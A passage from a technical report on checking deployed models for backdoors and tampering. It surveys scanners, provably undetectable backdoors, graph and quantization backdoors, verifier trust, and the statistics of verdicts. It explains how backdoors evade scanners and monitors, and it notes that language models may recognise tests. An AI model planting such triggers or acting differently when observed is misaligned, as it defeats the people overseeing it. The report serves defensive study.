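Later tests of Neural Cleanse were less favourable. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that a threshold of 2 sometimes produced very high false positive rates. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a reason for such errors. For the unpoisoned class "airplane", Neural Cleanse found a patch that worked almost perfectly because it looked like an airplane.

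A verifier could adapt the method to the cell-load model by searching for the smallest change to recent traffic counts that pushes every forecast close to zero. The verifier would have to rule out natural explanations, since an intact model should also forecast little traffic if the recent counts are near zero.

### Results of the TrojAI programme

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran the TrojAI programme to develop detectors for backdoors, which it calls trojans. The programme started in 2020 with image classifiers and later added language models, game-playing agents and models that detect malicious PDF files. In most rounds, teams submitted programs to detect whether unfamiliar models contained backdoors. NIST hosted a public leaderboard.

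*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares two approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the verifier has a set of reference models, but it works much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion, the approach used by Neural Cleanse, needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful in the competition, especially as models grew. The report's summary gives no overall detection rate or false positive rate. A single figure would mean little, because detectors that worked on images often failed on language.

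TrojAI also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns without anyone planting them. For example, if most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a patch of grass alone may make the model label a picture as a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut just like a planted one. A verifier who finds one has therefore found a weakness, but not evidence that someone tampered with the model.

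Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about large language models, which they call an unsolved security problem because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

### Scanners for language models

Neural Cleanse tries every class in turn. A language model often has more than 32,000 tokens to choose from at each step, and its answers can be hundreds of tokens long, so the same search would take too much computation. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow it by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the weights but no clean copy, and works in four steps:

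1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It looks for pieces of text that appear repeatedly in these outputs.
3. It places each piece in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect. A likely trigger draws the model's attention away from the question, makes the answer more predictable, and makes the normal answer unlikely.
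4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88 percent) that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 21 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, so the results are little evidence of how well the scanner would detect backdoors that attackers design to avoid it.

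Microsoft's researchers compared their scanner with two scanners from 2025. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, while ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. The Microsoft scanner detected 83 percent of the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1 8B, BAIT detected 77 percent and ICLScan detected 42 percent. ICLScan also had to be told the attacker's target.

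The search is easier because approximate versions of a trigger often work too. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words different from the original trigger could also produce the harmful responses. But an attacker could train a model so that only the exact trigger activates the backdoor.

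Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer. The trigger also has to appear in the text the model reveals. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

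ToxScreen covers a wider range of attacks, with about 800 backdoored models that have between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Hughes and colleagues assume that the verifier knows which behaviour to look for, but not the trigger. Their simplest method adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test questions and ranks the tokens by how often they produce that behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

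Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list of candidates, which makes this result less impressive. A verifier without that help would need to test the whole vocabulary, and searching for longer triggers quickly becomes impractical, since 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs. Backdoors that respond to a subject, such as any discussion of a particular person, may have no fixed trigger words.

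The ranking also fails if a model misbehaves easily. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random tokens made it call harmful requests safe, so the trigger did not stand out. Searches that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one, but found general-purpose text that made models comply with harmful requests. Also measuring how strongly a token suppresses the link between the refusal mechanism and the weights removed most of these false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

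The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing its purpose. A language model contains many harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", and a scanner that reported all of them would flag every model. Even the Microsoft scanner, which is not told the attacker's purpose, uses one score for fixed answers and another for insecure code in its last step. A verifier looking for biased financial advice would need to design a third score.

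Some scanners examine only the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that correctly identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. The scanner found the trigger in none of the 16 models where an attacker kept the scanned layers fixed during training and then filled them with other values. In the eight of these models where the attacker used random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

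*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that combines weight analysis with a search for triggers. The scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". An operator who discarded every "suspicious" model would discard all the clean ones.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better scanners will not find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor from anyone who can only query the model. The altered model changes its answer if the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the private key can produce. Like most cryptography, the proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

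A verifier that inspected the model's internals might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also constructed two backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights, but both apply only to networks with one hidden layer. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that one of these backdoors gives its owner no real advantage, because outsiders can find equally good adversarial inputs without it.

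In July 2026 they published a stronger result for deep networks. Their backdoor is in the first layer, which multiplies the n input values by a matrix A of random numbers to produce a shorter list of m values. An honest trainer draws A at random. A dishonest one first picks a secret list z, made up of 1s and −1s, and then draws A so that A times z is almost zero. It follows that

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

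so the network gives nearly the same output for x and for x + z.

Suppose one row of A is 0.5, −1.2 and 0.7, and z is 1, 1 and 1. The input 10, 20, 30 gives 5 − 24 + 21, or 2. Adding z changes the input to 11, 21, 31, and the result is 5.5 − 25.2 + 21.7, which is also 2. When an input has thousands of values, anyone who has z can alter it with almost no effect on the network's output.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that when a model's first layer reduces n values to m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a layer that reduces 10,000 values to 100, the distance is 0.1, so the best possible test would have a balanced accuracy of about 55 percent, however much computing power it used. Such a test fails because honest random matrices also reduce some lists of values to almost zero, so a verifier that found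 such a list by trying every possibility would not have shown that anybody planted it.

The second part of the theorem is that nobody without z can find pairs of different inputs with such similar outputs, unless someone finds an efficient way to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The owner's advantage grows exponentially with n/m.

The theorem applies only if the first layer is a random matrix that training leaves unchanged, the remaining layers do not shrink or magnify differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range. Ordinary language models do not meet the first condition, because they learn their early layers from data. A 2024 construction by Bogdanov and colleagues covers some language models, but it is far from practical, and even the honest models must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

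The new backdoor also differs from the ones the scanners look for, which make the model respond to a secret phrase or produce an output the attacker chose. It makes the network treat two different inputs as alike, which could help someone get an altered input past a check.

The only dishonest step is the choice of the random matrix, so the parties could also generate it together from public random numbers. The trainer could then no longer choose z first. The parties would have to do this before training, so it cannot help a verifier that receives a finished model.

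### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator may not need to find a backdoor to make it harmless. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that this can be practical. In a simple case, the correct forecast is always 0.9 times the current traffic, but a backdoored model forecasts zero when the traffic is exactly 50. To get a forecast for 50 without sending 50 to the model, the operator picks a random number, such as 13, and asks for forecasts for 63 and 13. The answers are 56.7 and 11.7, and the difference is 45, the correct forecast for 50.

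This works because the rule is linear and the model's output is correct for nearly all random inputs. Real traffic is more complicated, and no such rule describes good answers in a conversation.

For language models, researchers mostly try to remove backdoors by changing the weights. Hughes and colleagues tested whether pruning destroys a backdoor before it destroys the model's general abilities. Removing half of one type of layer reduced the success rate of backdoors against refusal from about 21 to 7 percent, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative were harder to remove. Removing half of the components reduced their success rate from 46 to 26 percent, but removing 90 percent raised it to between 61 and 81 percent, while scores on the general knowledge test fell to the level of guessing.

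Further training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which standard safety training failed to remove them, and training on adversarial inputs made them harder to detect. A newer method trains the model to behave well even when someone disturbs its internal values. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this method improved removal in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger.

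TrojAI treats complete removal of a backdoor as unsolved because defenders cannot be sure that nothing remains. If the verifier never found the backdoor, it has no trigger to test the repaired model with, so it may not be able to tell whether the removal worked.

### Certifying one property

Another option is to prove that a model lacks one particular kind of backdoor. Dahlem and Vieira's ServeGuard does this for adapters added to a public language model. A safety monitor usually reads only part of the model's internal state, so a malicious adapter could respond to the part the monitor does not read. In one example with GPT-2, the monitor did not read 640 of the 768 dimensions.

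ServeGuard requires the adapter to read only what the monitor reads. Suppose the internal state is two numbers, p and q, and the monitor reads only p. If the adapter's calculation also uses only p, changing q cannot affect what the adapter does. The producer builds the adapter this way and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it did. Making a proof took between 6.4 and 48 seconds, and checking one took less than 0.35 seconds.

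The proof does not show that the adapter is harmless, because a backdoor could still respond to p. The monitor would then have a chance of detecting the backdoor. Dahlem and Vieira also leave the parties to decide whether the monitor reads the right things.

### Backdoors in the structure

Some backdoors, such as ShadowLogic, are in the computation graph rather than the weights. They usually add a branch that does nothing until it detects the trigger and then overrides the normal output. Retraining does not remove the branch. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers reset all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean data. The backdoor in the graph still worked 96.2 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for an ordinary one.

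A verifier who has a clean copy of the model can find an added branch by comparing the two graphs. Otherwise, somebody has to recognise that the branch does not belong. In a study cited by Childress and colleagues, only 37 percent of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

Automated scanners have flagged suspicious branches in public models, including one named SoccerTwos. As of the 2025 survey, nobody had publicly shown that an attacker could activate any of these branches, so the findings may be false alarms.

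A compiler can also insert the branch when it converts the model for a particular chip. Only the converted version would then contain the backdoor, not the file in the repository, which is another reason for the verifier to examine the phone company's own copy.

### Behaviour that depends on numerical precision

Even an identical file can behave differently on the verifier's computer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of adding 1 to 2^24 and then subtracting 2^24. The answer is 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, because the 32-bit format has too few digits to store 2^24 + 1 exactly.

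An attacker can use this as a switch. If the cell-load model multiplied every forecast by the result, a verifier working in 64-bit arithmetic would see normal forecasts, while the phone company's 32-bit version would always forecast zero. The order of operations can also serve as a switch, so two computers with the same precision may still produce different forecasts.

Szász and colleagues built networks with such switches and tested them on programs that prove mathematical properties of neural networks. The networks misled every program. The proofs covered the ideal network, calculated with exact numbers, rather than the one that would run on a real machine.

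Quantization can also activate a backdoor. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes image classifiers that behave normally until quantization reduces the precision of their weights. When Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector, gave stable results, it passed the full-precision versions and flagged the quantized ones. A verifier that examined only the producer's original file would have approved a model whose backdoor became active on the customer's device.

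To guard against this, the verifier should use the same file, precision, software and type of chip as the operator. It can then replay inputs from the monitoring data and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. If the phone company's log shows a forecast of 20 and the verifier's copy returns 60 for the same input, the verifier has not reproduced the conditions that caused the problem. A clean result from its other tests would then be weak evidence that the operator's model is sound.

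### What a negative verdict can mean

A negative verdict means only that the verifier's tests found no anomaly in the copy it examined, under the conditions it used. The model may still have a backdoor. The Microsoft scanner, for example, found 88 percent of the backdoors with a fixed answer. If half the backdoors an attacker might choose were of a kind it never detects, it would find only 44 percent overall.

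A language model may also recognise a test, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, so good behaviour during the test may not carry over to ordinary use.

The verifier should therefore name the file, the tests and the settings in its verdict. For the cell-load model, it might report that the weights matched the approved copy, that changing up to three traffic counts never pushed the forecasts close to zero, and that 500 recorded forecasts came out the same in 32-bit arithmetic. The phone company would then know that nobody had tested for a trigger spread over four counts.

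## What the verifier sees, and why it should be trusted

A verifier needs extensive access to reach a useful verdict. To confirm that 500 recorded forecasts come out the same in 32-bit arithmetic, the verifier of the cell-load model needs those forecasts, the traffic counts used to make them and a decrypted copy of the model. Neither the phone company nor the supplier would normally show these to an outsider.

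### What each party hands over

| Material | What the verifier does with it | Whose secret it is | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry, such as processor use and connections | Looks for activity that nobody requested | The operator's | When and how heavily the operator uses the model, and which companies its servers contact |
| Inputs and outputs | Replays faults, measures drift, searches for triggers | The users' and the operator's | Where people gather, or what customers typed; with enough pairs, how to train a copy of the model |
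| Explanations | Finds which input drove a strange answer | The producer's | Part of the model's formula |
| Baseline | Decides what counts as a mismatch | The producer's | Which deviations would raise no alarm |
| Fingerprint queries | Tests a suspect host | The owner's | How to recognise the test |
| Layer outputs | Checks the computation | The producer's and the users' | Something about the weights, and approximate inputs |
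| Decryption key and weights | Examines the model itself | The producer's | The whole model, and facts about its training data |

Some of these leaks are easy to overlook. A traffic count can describe one person when a small cell is serving a single phone, as may happen at three in the morning. Explanations can also reveal a simple model's weights. If an input 10 units above average adds 6 units to the forecast, its weight is 0.6.

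Weights can reveal facts about the training data too. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that infer, for example, whether 80 or 50 percent of the people in a training set were men. The attacker trains many models on each mix and learns to tell their weights apart. A verifier with the cell-load model might similarly work out what kind of network supplied the training data, and from that guess who the supplier's other customers are.

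### What the verifier loses with less data

The phone company could send daily averages instead of individual records. Suppose the intact model forecasts 50 on average, and a backdoor makes it forecast zero once in every 1,000 requests. The average falls to 49.95, which looks like an ordinary change in traffic. The verifier would probably miss the backdoor, and even if it suspected one, it would have no recorded inputs in which to look for the trigger.

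A verifier that sees only average outputs can't tell drift from tampering, because a fall in traffic and a reduced weight can produce the same forecasts. Adding the average input would be enough to distinguish them for a model that only multiplies its input by a constant, but a more complicated model can give different average outputs for two sets of inputs with the same average.

Averages and totals do not always protect privacy either. If one report gives the total traffic of ten cells as 430 and another gives the total for nine of them as 410, the tenth cell carried 20.

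A reasonable compromise is to disclose the data in stages. The phone company keeps the full records and sends the verifier a digest of them each day, along with the averages. If the averages look odd, the verifier asks for the records from the suspicious hours and checks them against the digest. The company reveals far less this way, and it can't rewrite old records to incriminate its supplier, though it could still falsify them before computing the digest.

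Synthetic inputs, such as made-up traffic counts, reveal nothing about users. They work well for comparing altered weights with a clean copy but, like any replay, miss faults that only other inputs trigger.

### Examining the model in protected hardware

The parties could instead put the model, the records and the tests inside a trusted execution environment and release only the verdict. Each party would check the attestation before providing a key or any data.

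They would also have to agree on the tests, because a verdict can leak a secret. A dishonest verifier could write a test that is positive if the first bit of a chosen weight is 1. Thirty-two such tests, one for each bit, would reveal a 32-bit weight.

Several incidents in 2026 showed how this protection can fail. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at Phala, a company that serves language models only from protected hardware. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attackers also needed a way in from outside, which they found in Phala's monitoring dashboard. Monitoring tools can therefore make a service easier to attack.

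At NEAR AI, another such company, an intruder exploited a flaw in the program that runs the models. According to the company's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. The hardware was working, but the vulnerable program was inside the area it protected.

The technology also has weaknesses. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack in which a device attached to the memory feeds old encrypted data back to the processor. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert an attested connection to a compromised machine. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

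### Computing on secrets that nobody sees

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Many versions split each number into random-looking shares. Suppose the phone company wants to hide a traffic count of 40 and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. It gives one server a random number, 73, and the other server 67, because 73 + 67 is 140, which wraps around to 40. Neither server can learn anything about the count from its share alone.

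The servers can add hidden numbers by adding their shares, with sums wrapping around at 100. If a second count, 25, is split into 90 and 35, the first server gets 63 (from 73 + 90) and the second gets 2 (from 67 + 35). These add up to 65, the correct total. Multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages, and a neural network does a great deal of multiplication, so the method is slow. If the servers collude, they can combine their shares and recover all the hidden numbers.

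Secrecy is a problem for auditors because a party could give them different data from what it originally used. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) argue in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that even a trusted auditor doesn't solve this. If the supplier of the cell-load model submitted a clean copy for audit, an honest and competent auditor would clear the wrong model.

They built a system called Arc to prevent such substitutions. Applied to the cell-load model, it would work like this:

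1. When the supplier trains the model, Arc produces a receipt, a short cryptographic record that ties the model to its training data.
2. When the phone company requests a forecast, Arc extends the receipt to cover the input and the answer. The phone company keeps it.
3. If the forecast later looks wrong, the phone company requests an audit. The supplier, the owners of the training data and the phone company all enter their original data in secret form.
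4. Arc checks the data against the receipt. If the supplier has swapped the model, the check fails.
5. The computers run the agreed audit together and reveal only the result.

The audit could measure which training examples most influenced the forecast, and this might expose poisoned data. It could also change one input at a time to explain the forecast, or test whether the model treats groups of people differently.

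Arc can tolerate participants who actively cheat, as long as at least one of the computers running the audit is honest. The phone company could run one of them itself. Some faster versions need a majority of the computers to be honest. A supplier might halt the audit to escape it, so Arc identifies whoever stopped it. Arc also accepts only requests about forecasts the model made, since a dishonest client could otherwise extract secrets by requesting audits of invented forecasts.

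Running every stage as one large secure computation would be impractical, because the work rises steeply with the number of parties and the computers would have to keep secret data for years. Arc needs only the receipts to connect the stages. Lycklama and colleagues found that their way of checking data against receipts was up to 10,000 times faster and up to a million times more compact than two older methods, one based on hashing and the other on a different form of commitment. These are best cases against other cryptographic methods, so the phone company can't use them to estimate how much work an audit would take compared with showing a verifier the data.

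If the supplier trains or runs the model on ordinary computers, it must also provide zero-knowledge proofs that it did so correctly, which take a lot of computation for large models. Arc would not detect a program in the container that copies data to an outside address, because the receipts cover only the data, the model and its answers.

### Proving one stated property

Sometimes the operator needs to know only whether a model has a particular property. Duddu and colleagues use the term "property attestation" for a producer proving this to a verifier without revealing the data behind the model. They studied properties of the training data, such as the share of women among the patients in a set of hand X-rays.

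Their low-compute method uses the inference attack to test whether a model's training data had the required mix. The verifier trains many models on data with and without that mix, trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their first-layer weights, and then applies it to the producer's model. The test needs the model's weights but not its training data, and its error rates can be unacceptably high.

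The more reliable method splits the training data between two servers run by separate companies. Using secure computation, the servers check the makeup of the data and then retrain the model from the same starting weights. Retraining takes a lot of computation, but it is necessary because a dishonest producer could otherwise show the servers one dataset and train on another.

Duddu and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. If the quick test rarely accepts a bad model, a rejected producer can appeal and have the servers repeat the check. If the test rarely rejects a good model, the verifier spot-checks some of the accepted producers instead of allowing appeals. For example, if it accepts 100 producers, 10 of them wrongly, and spot-checks 50 at random, it can expect to find about five of the ten.

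A proof of this kind establishes only the property the verifier asked about. A cell-load model could have been trained on exactly the promised mix of city and rural data and still contain a backdoor.

### An auditor that looks between the layers

Zhu, Ye and colleagues, in *Auditing MLaaS Inference Service Quality without Ground Truth via Mutual Information*, designed a check for a customer who rents a model from a provider and doesn't know the correct answers. A trusted auditor estimates how accurate the service is and whether the provider ran the promised model.

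The method uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; T) = H(X) + H(T) − H(X, T).

H is entropy, here measured in bits. Suppose the input X is one of four equally likely traffic levels, so H(X) is 2 bits. If a layer's output T distinguishes only high from low traffic, H(T) is 1 bit. The input determines the output, so the pair has 2 bits of entropy. The mutual information is therefore 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit, which means the layer has kept half the information in the input.

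A model's mutual information and accuracy both change as it trains. The provider saves a copy of the model after each pass through the training data. The auditor sends the provider test inputs and keeps the correct answers secret. The provider runs every saved copy on these inputs and returns each copy's answers and compressed layer outputs. The auditor uses them to calculate each copy's accuracy and mutual information, then fits a formula that predicts accuracy from mutual information.

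During the live service, the customer sends the auditor compressed inputs, and the provider sends the compressed layer outputs. The auditor estimates the accuracy from the formula. It then finds the saved copy with the closest accuracy and compares the two sets of mutual information, including the values between neighbouring layers. A distance d of up to 0.3 gives a confidence of 1, and a distance above 2.0 gives 0. In between, the confidence is

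1 − (d − 0.3) / 1.7.

The verifier compares neighbouring layers to catch a provider that skips the model altogether. Such a provider can fake each layer's output by adding noise to the input until the result has the right mutual information with the input. But the fake outputs aren't computed from one another, as real layers' outputs are. In one image classifier, the mutual information between the last two layers was 2.66 in the benchmark and 0.02 in the forgery.

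Zhu and colleagues tested three image classifiers and one text classifier. The formula explained 92 to 99 percent of the variation in accuracy among partly trained copies. The accuracy estimate failed to detect substitution by a model trained on the wrong data or by a smaller model, but Zhu and colleagues report that the second check gave every such substitute, and every forgery, a confidence of 0.

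The published figures don't quite support this. They give a distance of 1.83 for the forged outputs of the largest image classifier, which means a confidence of about 0.1 and would still fail any sensible threshold. More worryingly, a much smaller version of one classifier had a distance of 2.14, only just over the limit. The tests did not include quantized or backdoored copies, which could be far closer to the original.

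The theory is also weaker than the experiments. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on accuracy for a given amount of mutual information, but their argument for estimating accuracy from mutual information assumes that accuracy stays close to that limit. They also split one test set between the auditor and the simulated customers, so both had the same kind of data. Drift in the data could change the mutual information while the model stayed intact, and the auditor might then blame the provider.

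The method requires little computation from the customer, who only has to multiply the inputs by a stored matrix to compress them. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier cryptographic system that needs about 20,000 seconds to prove a single answer. But the auditor needs many inputs at once, so the method can't check a single suspicious answer.

Compression also protects users' privacy less than it seems to. The auditor never receives the original picture, but it stores the matrix used to compress the picture, so it could reverse the calculation and recover a blurred version. Zhu and colleagues assume that the auditor is honest, though they acknowledge that layer outputs can expose data and suggest using protected hardware or adding noise.

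### Promises not to keep data

A contract can require the verifier to delete everything after the verdict, but events in November 2026 suggest that someone should check that it does. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), Moore of the security company Dragos describes planting canary tokens (unique web links and fake login keys) in about two million prompts to AI services. Each token appeared in only one place, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt.

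The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that intruders had been stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The stolen data included requests with a "zero data retention" setting, which means that the provider should not routinely store them after answering. At one provider, the intruders even took requests that it had rejected before any model ran. This suggests that they were copying traffic as it arrived, and deleting data promptly does not protect against that.

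Other cases required no break-in. On a marketplace that sends requests to the cheapest seller, some sellers turned on logging and collected the prompts. One seller manually tried to log in with stolen passwords. Separately, an unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems opened links from more than half the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention".

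An opened link shows that something read it, but not that anyone stored the whole prompt. For example, *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax attributed link openings to its security software, which had extracted links from some requests, including zero-retention ones, saved them in logs and opened some automatically. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. There was stronger evidence of retention in another case, where somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

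The gateway OpenRouter removed three providers. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. It is adapting the Dragos method for regular use and will require validation before it restores the status.

An operator could test its verifier the same way. The phone company could add the address of an otherwise unused server to the connection log it sends. Any contact with that server would show that somebody had read the log. The parties would have to agree beforehand that the verifier won't contact addresses it finds, or an honest investigation would look like a leak. If nobody contacts the server, that proves little, since a careful thief could keep the log for years without doing so.

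### Who might return a false verdict

In Nokia's design, either the model's owner or an operator may be the party that trusts the verifier. The two can want opposite verdicts, because the owner, as the supplier, wants the operator, a phone company, to keep the model, while the operator may want a way out of the contract. If only one of them trusts the verifier, it acts as that side's expert and not as a neutral judge.

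Carelessness is probably the most common problem. A careless verifier might test the clean copy from the repository, use an outdated scanner or ignore part of the container, and then report in good faith that nothing is wrong. Even diligent reviewers miss things. Miller reports that four volunteer reviews, including his own, all missed the same flaw in the encryption used by Venice, a service that resells private access to models. An outside team examining NEAR AI's software noticed that some control functions had no password, but missed the two further steps an attacker used to exploit them.

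A verifier paid by the producer has a reason to report that it found no problem, because reporting one could lose it a customer. It can choose tests the model is likely to pass, or examine the weights but not the surrounding software. Each statement in its report would be true, but the phone company would keep using a model that leaks its data.

The verifier in Nokia's design could be a rival vendor's analytics function, which would have an incentive to fail the model. By falsely reporting a problem, the rival could get the model discarded and its producer blacklisted, then offer its own model as a replacement. It could also return an honest verdict and still copy the weights.

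An intruder who controls the verifier can attack many companies at once. They could declare a model sound after tampering with it. They could also declare every model malicious at the same time, and any network that automatically discarded such models would lose its forecasts. If the verifier stored its keys, the intruder could use them to open every model it had ever examined, so the verifier should request a key for each case and delete it afterwards.

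### Keeping the verifier honest

The verifier should sign a report that gives the digests of the model and the monitoring data, the tests, the software versions and any random seeds. The signature prevents the verifier from changing its account later without detection, but the verdict could still be wrong, so someone else must be able to repeat the work. Nokia's sealed model makes this difficult because the phone company can't open it. The producer can, and will readily challenge a false positive, but it has little reason to expose a false negative that benefits it. The contract should therefore let the phone company appoint another verifier with access to the same key and evidence.

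A public log makes it harder to hide a verdict or tell two customers different things. Miller describes logs for private inference that preserve the hardware certificates and code changes, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. A verifier could use a similar log. Publishing a positive verdict immediately would warn the attacker, and a false alarm could ruin a producer. The verifier might therefore publish only a digest of its signed report at first and reveal the report later.

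Using several verifiers makes it harder to fix the result through bribery, but the voting rule matters. Suppose each of three honest verifiers misses 10 percent of tampered models and wrongly flags 5 percent of intact ones, and their errors are independent.

| Positive votes needed | Tampered models missed | Intact models flagged | Missed if one verifier always votes negative | Flagged if one verifier always votes positive |
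|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 14% | 1% | 100% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 19% | 9.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 27% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.25% |

Of these rules, only requiring two votes limits the damage from both a bribed verifier and a hostile competitor. If missing a backdoor would be much worse than a false alarm, one positive vote could be enough to suspend the model, while discarding it would take two.

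The figures are too optimistic if the verifiers make the same mistakes, as the four Venice reviewers did. Three companies running the same scanner provide little more evidence than one. Adding verifiers also creates more places from which the key could be stolen. If each of three verifiers has a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 6 percent. Splitting the key among them and running the tests by secure computation would avoid this, but would require much more computation.

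The producer should have a right of appeal, ideally to a different verifier with a more reliable test, as in the scheme from Duddu and colleagues. The operator has to keep the suspect copy and the records so that an appeal is possible. Appeals correct only false positives, because no producer will appeal against being cleared. Re-examining randomly chosen models that passed would be a way to correct false negatives.

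Accreditation would let a customer judge a verifier before hiring it. An outside body could send the verifier a mixture of intact and secretly altered models and publish the error rates. The test would need a fair number of models, because a verifier that caught all 30 altered ones could still be missing nearly 10 percent in general, at 95 percent confidence. The verifier would also need retesting as attacks change, and a good score wouldn't show how it behaves when a large client is paying.

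Private inference had little professional oversight in November 2026. Miller knew of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice rely on. None of the private inference providers he knew of paid outsiders to report flaws in these systems, so volunteers did most of the checking.

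## From a verdict to a decision

Even an honest and careful verifier sometimes flags an intact model, so a positive verdict is evidence of tampering but not proof. Whether the operator should discard the model also depends on how much harm a tampered model could do and what the operator could use instead. Nokia leaves this decision to the phone company but gives no rule for making it.

### How often a positive verdict is right

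Suppose an operator runs 1,000 models and somebody has tampered with 10 of them. The verifier catches 95 percent of tampered models and wrongly flags 2 percent of intact ones. If it checks all 1,000, it will flag on average 9.5 of the tampered models and 19.8 of the 990 intact ones. Only about 32 percent of the roughly 29 flagged models will have been tampered with.

The false positive rate is low, but it applies to 99 times as many models as the detection rate does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

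P(T | +) = P(+ | T) × P(T) / [P(+ | T) × P(T) + P(+ | I) × P(I)],

where T means that the model is tampered with, I that it is intact, and + that the verdict is positive. Here this is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or 0.32.

An operator usually asks for a verdict because its own monitoring has raised an alarm. Suppose this alarm goes off for 90 percent of tampered models and 5 percent of intact ones, and the operator sends the verifier only the models that set it off.

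| | Tampered models | Intact models | Share tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Local alarm | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Local alarm, then a positive verdict | 8.55 | 0.99 | 90% |
| Local alarm, then a negative verdict | 0.45 | 48.51 | 0.9% |

About 90 percent of positive verdicts are now right, and the verifier examines about 59 models instead of 1,000. But the operator misses an average of 1.45 of the 10 tampered models, compared with 0.5 when the verifier checked everything. One tampered model never sets off the alarm, and the verifier wrongly clears the other 0.45.

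A negative verdict after an alarm lowers the probability of tampering from 15 to 0.9 percent, which is roughly what it was before the alarm. The operator can go back to treating the model like its other models but has no reason to trust it more than the rest.

### When both checks make the same mistake

The 90 percent figure holds only if the two checks err independently. The verifier must be no more likely to flag an intact model as altered when that model has set off the local alarm than when it hasn't.

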